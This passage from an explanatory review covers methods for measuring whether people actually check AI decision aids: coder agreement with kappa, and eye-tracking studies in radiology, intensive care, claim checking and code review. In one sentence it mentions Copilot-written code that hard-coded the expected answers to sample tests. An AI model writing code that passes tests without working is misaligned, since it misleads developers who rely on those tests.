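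The coders should not know whether an operator caught the error or where she looked. A coder who knows that the operator rejected the diagnosis may code "the flow was low" as a comparison, and part of the agreement between reports and detections would then come from the coder's knowledge.

Two people should code the same remarks so that researchers can see how far the results depend on personal judgment. Suppose they classify 60 remarks into the three categories and agree on 48, or 80 percent. Some agreement would occur by chance. If each coder puts 50 percent of the remarks into the first category, 30 percent into the second and 20 percent into the third, the expected chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38 percent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

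κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The coders' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.80 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38), or 0.68, about two-thirds of the agreement possible beyond chance. High agreement shows that the coders apply the rule consistently, but both could be mistaking "I checked" for evidence of a comparison.

### When should researchers ask?

A retrospective report should begin as soon as the operator accepts or rejects the diagnosis. Ideally, the simulation stops at that moment, so that the plant's response doesn't give her feedback on her decision. If she sees the temperature keep rising after she accepts the diagnosis, she may conclude that she had doubts all along.

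As in the sequence of questions described earlier, the open report should come before any question about the flow. The operator may forget the reading while she is talking, so the report should be brief. If recall is as important to the study as the report, the researchers can ask half of the operators for the flow first and use the other half's reports to see what people say without a hint that the flow matters.

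After the recall question, the researchers can show participants a replay of their gaze with the readings hidden, then ask whether any reading conflicted with the diagnosis. They should not reveal the correct diagnosis until the end.

Concurrent reports don't fit easily into this sequence. An operator who has said "fifteen" aloud during the task is likely to remember it better than one who read it silently, so her recall score doesn't show how well people remember a value they have only looked at. Researchers who want both concurrent reports and recall scores can collect them from separate groups, then compare the groups' detection rates to see whether talking affected how well people checked.

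## Do the findings hold for AI decision aids?

Most of the aids in the earlier experiments followed fixed rules or a script, and people could check their messages against a few readings. Many newer aids are machine-learning models, which learn from examples how to classify images, answer questions or write programs. The plant operator can reject "pump 2 has failed" after reading one number, but a radiologist who doubts a model's claim that an X-ray shows a tumour has to check the X-ray itself, which a colleague might read differently. This makes it harder to define what counts as looking at the contradicting data, and the definition can change a study's results.

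### Finding the evidence in an image

Suppose an aid wrongly reports that a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs. Much of the evidence against this is in the lower corners of the lungs, where fluid would blunt a normally sharp angle. If the area of interest is the whole X-ray, a reader who studied only the heart counts as having looked at that evidence. If it covers only the two corners, a reader who saw them in peripheral vision counts as not having looked. For other false reports, it is unclear where to draw the border of the area. For example, overlapping ribs can look like a nodule, and a reader may recognise a rib by following its outline well beyond the spot that the aid marked.

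Some aids draw their output on the image. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected nodules. A radiologist looking inside a box sees the aid's output and the raw data together, so gaze cannot be used to distinguish noticing the box from checking what is in it.

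Of the 180 X-rays, 120 contained a nodule or a larger mass. The researchers placed the boxes themselves to imitate an aid that marks 80 percent of these lesions and leaves 80 percent of healthy images unmarked. They told the radiologists to expect this accuracy. The radiologists read every image with the boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them.

When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner than without the box and looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer. Matsumoto and colleagues call this pattern "find fast, verify thoroughly". The longer looks are weak evidence of verification, because a box attracts the eye whether or not the reader doubts it. The radiologists also always did the session with boxes first, so they may have read more slowly partly because they were still getting used to the set-up. The main gaze analysis covers only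 the correct boxes, so it does not show how long anyone looked at a false one.

The researchers did record how often each radiologist followed the boxes:

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a correct box | 83 percent | 99 percent | 85 percent |
| Followed a false box on a healthy image | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Median reading time with a correct box | 14.6 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
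| Median share of the lungs covered by gaze, with a correct box | 86 percent | 53 percent | 74 percent |

Radiologist 2 looked at the smallest part of each image and followed the most false boxes, as expected under the weak claim. The aid missed 12 lesions on images where it drew no boxes. Radiologist 2 found 8 of these when reading without the aid but only 2 when reading with it. The other two radiologists found slightly more of them with the aid.

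Three readers are enough to show that people can respond very differently to the same aid. The Wilson intervals are 39 to 86 percent for 8 false boxes out of 12 and 1 to 35 percent for 1 out of 12, so the difference probably does not depend on which 12 images the researchers chose. The sample is too small to show how common each response is. Even if the three were a random sample, one in three would be compatible with 6 to 79 percent of radiologists behaving like radiologist 2. The results also cannot show that brief looks lead people to accept false boxes, since radiologist 2 may have differed from the others in many other ways.

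### More looks at the image, but few more detections

A larger experiment compared participants' gaze with whether they rejected wrong advice. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half of the participants could open a card listing the region to check and the signs to look for, but not a diagnosis.

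When the advice was wrong, participants who had the card switched their gaze between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.1 seconds versus 4.3). The extra switches may reflect comparison, but they may also reflect uncertainty or the card's instruction to go back to the image.

Participants with the card rejected 56.5 percent of the wrong advice, and those without it rejected 51.2 percent, with 168 decisions in each group. Even if we treat the decisions as independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 16 percentage points. The card clearly changed where people looked, but the experiment can't show whether it helped them catch errors. Han and colleagues caution that gaze does not directly demonstrate verification.

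They also logged whether participants did something to check the advice, such as zooming in on the X-ray or opening the card. Their percentages imply the following counts for the wrong advice, with both groups combined:

| | Rejected the wrong advice | Accepted it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged checking action | 71 | 40 | 111 |
| No logged action | 110 | 115 | 225 |
| Total | 181 | 155 | 336 |

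Participants rejected the wrong advice 64 percent of the time after a logged action to check it, compared with 49 percent without one. They still accepted it in more than a third of the cases where they had taken such an action. We can't tell from the 225 cases without a logged action what happens when people fail to look, because participants could see the whole X-ray without clicking.

In the 40 cases of checking and accepting, participants behaved like the AutoCAMS students who opened every reading and still followed the false diagnosis. Nearly all the students who worked without that aid could interpret the readings, but Han and colleagues had no group who read the X-rays without advice. Some of their participants may therefore have inspected the right region carefully and been unable to tell whether it showed fluid.

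Participants in both groups looked at the X-ray more when the advice was wrong. They may have noticed a conflict, but the same six X-rays came with wrong advice for everyone, so those X-rays may have needed more study whatever the advice. The researchers adjusted for a rough rating of difficulty, which only partly solves the problem. A better design would pair each X-ray with correct advice for half of the participants and wrong advice for the other half.

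### When experts disagree about the answer

Han and colleagues counted advice as wrong if it disagreed with the X-ray's label in a public dataset. If a label was mistaken, a participant who read the image correctly and agreed with the AI would count as having missed an error. Disputes over the correct answer also affect gaze measures, because researchers can't identify which data contradict the advice until they know that the advice is wrong.

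Researchers could have several experts judge each case without seeing the AI's advice and mark the evidence they relied on. A look would then count only if it fell on evidence that most of the experts had marked. Researchers could also choose cases that a later test, such as a biopsy, had settled, or use advice so extreme that few experts would defend it.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) studied extreme AI advice in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. Intensive-care doctors assessed simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommended doses, with four kinds of explanation, and could change their own prescriptions. Each doctor saw four patients with safe recommendations and two with unsafe ones. Usable gaze data came from 19 doctors.

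Because a doctor can move part of the way towards a recommended dose, the researchers measured acceptance on a scale:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (recommended dose − initial dose)

A doctor who first chose 100 millilitres an hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150 would score 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. The researchers found no clear correlation between this measure of how far doctors followed the AI and the number of fixations, for either safe or unsafe advice. With 19 doctors, however, the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

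After the experiment, the doctors rated how useful each kind of explanation was, and their ratings did not correlate with how often they had fixated on it. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports alone miss important parts of how people interact with an AI. But the mismatch could equally mean that fixations are a poor measure of usefulness. A doctor may understand a helpful chart at a glance, yet need many fixations to read a long text that turns out to be useless.

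*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same experiment, covers all 38 doctors who took part. The researchers asked whether the doctors would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The 29 percent may reflect real disagreement about treatment, since the best doses for sepsis are unknown.

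The doctors with gaze data looked more at the AI's screen after unsafe advice than after safe advice, but they did not look more at the patient's chart or the vital signs monitor. Looking at the AI's screen is not verification, because the screen shows the AI's own output. Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors did not go back to the clinical data to investigate why the advice might be unsafe.

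They may not have needed to, because they had examined the patient, read the chart and chosen their own doses before the advice appeared. A doctor who has just seen that a patient's blood pressure is high doesn't need to look at the monitor again to reject a large dose of a drug that raises it. The memory exception to the weak claim may matter more in medicine than at the plant, because a doctor often forms an opinion before consulting the aid.

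### Checking a text

A text can contradict a claim without any one sentence doing so. Suppose an AI says an architect attended the opening of her bridge. One paragraph of the source text says she died in 1890, and another says the bridge opened in 1894. A researcher who counts a look at either sentence as checking would credit readers who saw only one date and could not have found the contradiction. Readers need to see both dates, though they don't have to look back and forth between them.

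Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, avoided this problem by treating the claim and all its evidence as one area of interest, so they could not tell whether someone was rereading the claim or checking it. Each of the 54 participants judged 12 claims as true or false. Four came without AI advice, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice.

Participants looked at this area more when the advice was incorrect than when it was correct. Unlike Han and colleagues, the researchers prepared both correct and incorrect advice for every claim, so the extra looks are better evidence that people noticed a conflict. Participants judged 82 percent of the claims correctly with incorrect advice, 77 percent with correct advice and 78 percent with none. These differences were not statistically significant, so there was no sign that wrong advice misled people. However, participants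 were more confident with incorrect advice than with none (5.8 compared with 5.2 on a seven-point scale) without being significantly more accurate.

This AI was wrong half the time, so participants had little reason to rely on it. They also had to say whether they thought each piece of advice was correct, which would have reminded them to check the next one. People may check less when they use an AI that is right 95 percent of the time and never have to answer this question.

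Sun and colleagues also trained models to predict from gaze and pupil data whether a person's decision was correct. Most models were right about 79 percent of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that eye tracking carries "robust information" about correctness. But participants were correct about 79 percent of the time, so a model that always predicted "correct" would have done as well.

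A fairer test is how often a model scores a randomly chosen correct decision above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would get 50 percent, and the best model that used only eye data on all the claims got 62 percent. The eye data therefore contained little information about whether someone had judged a claim correctly.

### Checking code

Some errors in a computer program are omissions. If the program has no instructions for an empty input, there is no faulty line for a developer to look at. The data that contradict the code are in the program's specification, or in what happens when someone runs it.

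Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 participants, most of them students, three small Java programs. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, had written parts of the programs from prompts that the researchers chose because they led to errors. The programs contained 12 known bugs. In one, the code for creating a lion gave it feathers, which a reader could spot from the line itself and general knowledge. Another bug in the same code gave the lion the wrong conservation status, and the reader needed the task instructions to notice it. In at least two of the bugs, the code left out a case it should have handled.

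The researchers' software assigned each fixation to a single word or symbol in the code. This is much more precise than treating a whole X-ray as one area, but even a small tracking error can assign a fixation to the line above or below.

Gaze measures also miss some of the checking that developers do. Participants often ran the program to see whether it worked, which can reveal a bug to a developer who hasn't looked at the line that causes it. But running the program isn't always an independent check. In one task, Copilot had written the expected answers to the sample tests into the code, so a developer who tried only those samples would have seen correct results. Participants also used Copilot to write comments explaining code. A developer who checks the code against such a comment is comparing two outputs of the AI, and a gaze measure with "comments" as an area of interest would count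 this as checking.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, knew that Copilot had written the code. They fixed 58 percent of the bugs, compared with 45 percent in the other group, and spent more time fixating on the material (254 seconds per task compared with 207). Knowing about Copilot probably caused them to fix more bugs, though the evidence is only moderately strong (p = 0.04). We can't conclude that looking longer helped, because they also tended to trace connections through the code more often and to use Copilot more, either of which could explain the difference.

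Tang and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.10 between success and the ratio of time spent on code to time spent on comments. They report totals and averages for each task, not whether a person had looked at the evidence for a particular bug before fixing or missing it. Researchers could determine this from gaze data for single words if the bug has a definite location.

All the participants knew they had to find and repair faults, so they were probably more alert than during ordinary work. The study also used an early version of Copilot. Newer coding models probably make fewer conspicuous errors, and a developer who looks at a plausible but faulty line may be less likely to notice the fault.

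### A planted check that almost nobody passed

Researchers can test whether people are reading by planting an instruction instead of an error. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment that did this. Participants predicted whether university students would drop out. For each student, they saw a table of data, made a first prediction, saw an AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most conditions), and then made a final decision. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer.

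Of the participants who saw the instruction, 87 percent did not follow it. The researchers first concluded that almost nobody had taken the task seriously, but later decided the test was too well hidden. Across the whole experiment, participants improved from 65.5 percent correct on their first prediction to 72.3 percent on their final one, and those who decided quickly did no worse than those who took longer.

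The test was in the easiest case of the experiment, where every participant had already chosen the correct answer and the AI agreed with them. They had little reason to read an explanation of something they already believed, so skipping it made sense and wasn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. Participants generally spent longer on the final decision when the AI disagreed with them.

The test also didn't separate noticing the instruction from obeying it. Someone who read it might have thought it was a mistake by the AI and kept the right answer. If 40 percent of participants had noticed the instruction and a third of those had obeyed it, the pass rate would have been the 13 percent that the researchers observed. Since the instruction was in the AI's explanation, a participant who carefully checked the suggestion against the student's data but didn't read the explanation would also have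 failed.

The improvement in accuracy doesn't prove that people were careful. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73.3 percent), so participants who accepted every suggestion without reading anything would have scored slightly above the actual average. Spillner and colleagues recorded decision times but not gaze, so it is even harder to tell whether people read the explanations.

A planted check measures care only if a careful person would find it. Researchers can test this by asking a separate group to read every explanation closely and report anything odd. If 90 percent of this group found the hidden instruction, missing it in the main experiment would suggest inattention. If only 30 percent did, most people who missed it could have been reading normally. A false suggestion that conflicts with the student's data is usually a better test than a hidden instruction, because people have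 to find the conflict to do the task well.

### Which measures are missing?

None of these studies combined gaze and error detection with a recall probe and a think-aloud report:

| Study | Gaze | Detection of wrong output | Recall | Verbal report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nagendran and colleagues and Festor and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Ratings only |
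| Tang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Interview and workload ratings |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Ratings only |
| Han and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Spillner and colleagues | No, only decision times | Yes | No | Questionnaire |

If we leave out ratings and questionnaires, only Tang and colleagues collected more than two of the four measures. They interviewed participants about their general strategies after all three tasks, so the interviews could not show what someone had been thinking while looking at a particular bug. Nagendran and colleagues decided against a think-aloud, partly because talking might have changed how the doctors approached the task.

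Other research on AI aids uses eye tracking to study trust. *Evaluating the Effects of Consequences of Error on Trust in AI-Aided Task* (2025), for example, examined how the consequences of an error affect trust in an AI-assisted experiment with 35 participants. Trust may influence how much people check, but a measure of trust does not show whether they checked a particular output.

These studies can't explain why people accept wrong output after looking at the evidence, because they included no recall probes or reports from the moment of decision. A participant in Han and colleagues' experiment who zoomed in on the X-ray and accepted the wrong advice may have been thinking about something else, failed to recognise that the lungs were clear, or seen that they were clear and trusted the AI more than their own judgment. Manzey and colleagues could begin to separate such explanations because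 each reading had a definite value that they could ask participants to recall. An X-ray has no such value, but researchers could hide the image and ask whether the lower corners of the lungs looked sharp or blunted. For code, they could ask what a line did, and for a text, what the evidence contained.

It is also unclear whether looking at information without taking it in is more common with AI aids than with older ones. The studies differ in how often the aid was wrong, how hard the evidence was to interpret and whether participants expected errors, and any of these could affect error detection. To isolate the effect of the aid, researchers would have to give people the same cases and the same wrong advice, and vary only whether the advice came as a short message or with the kind of fluent explanation an AI can write.
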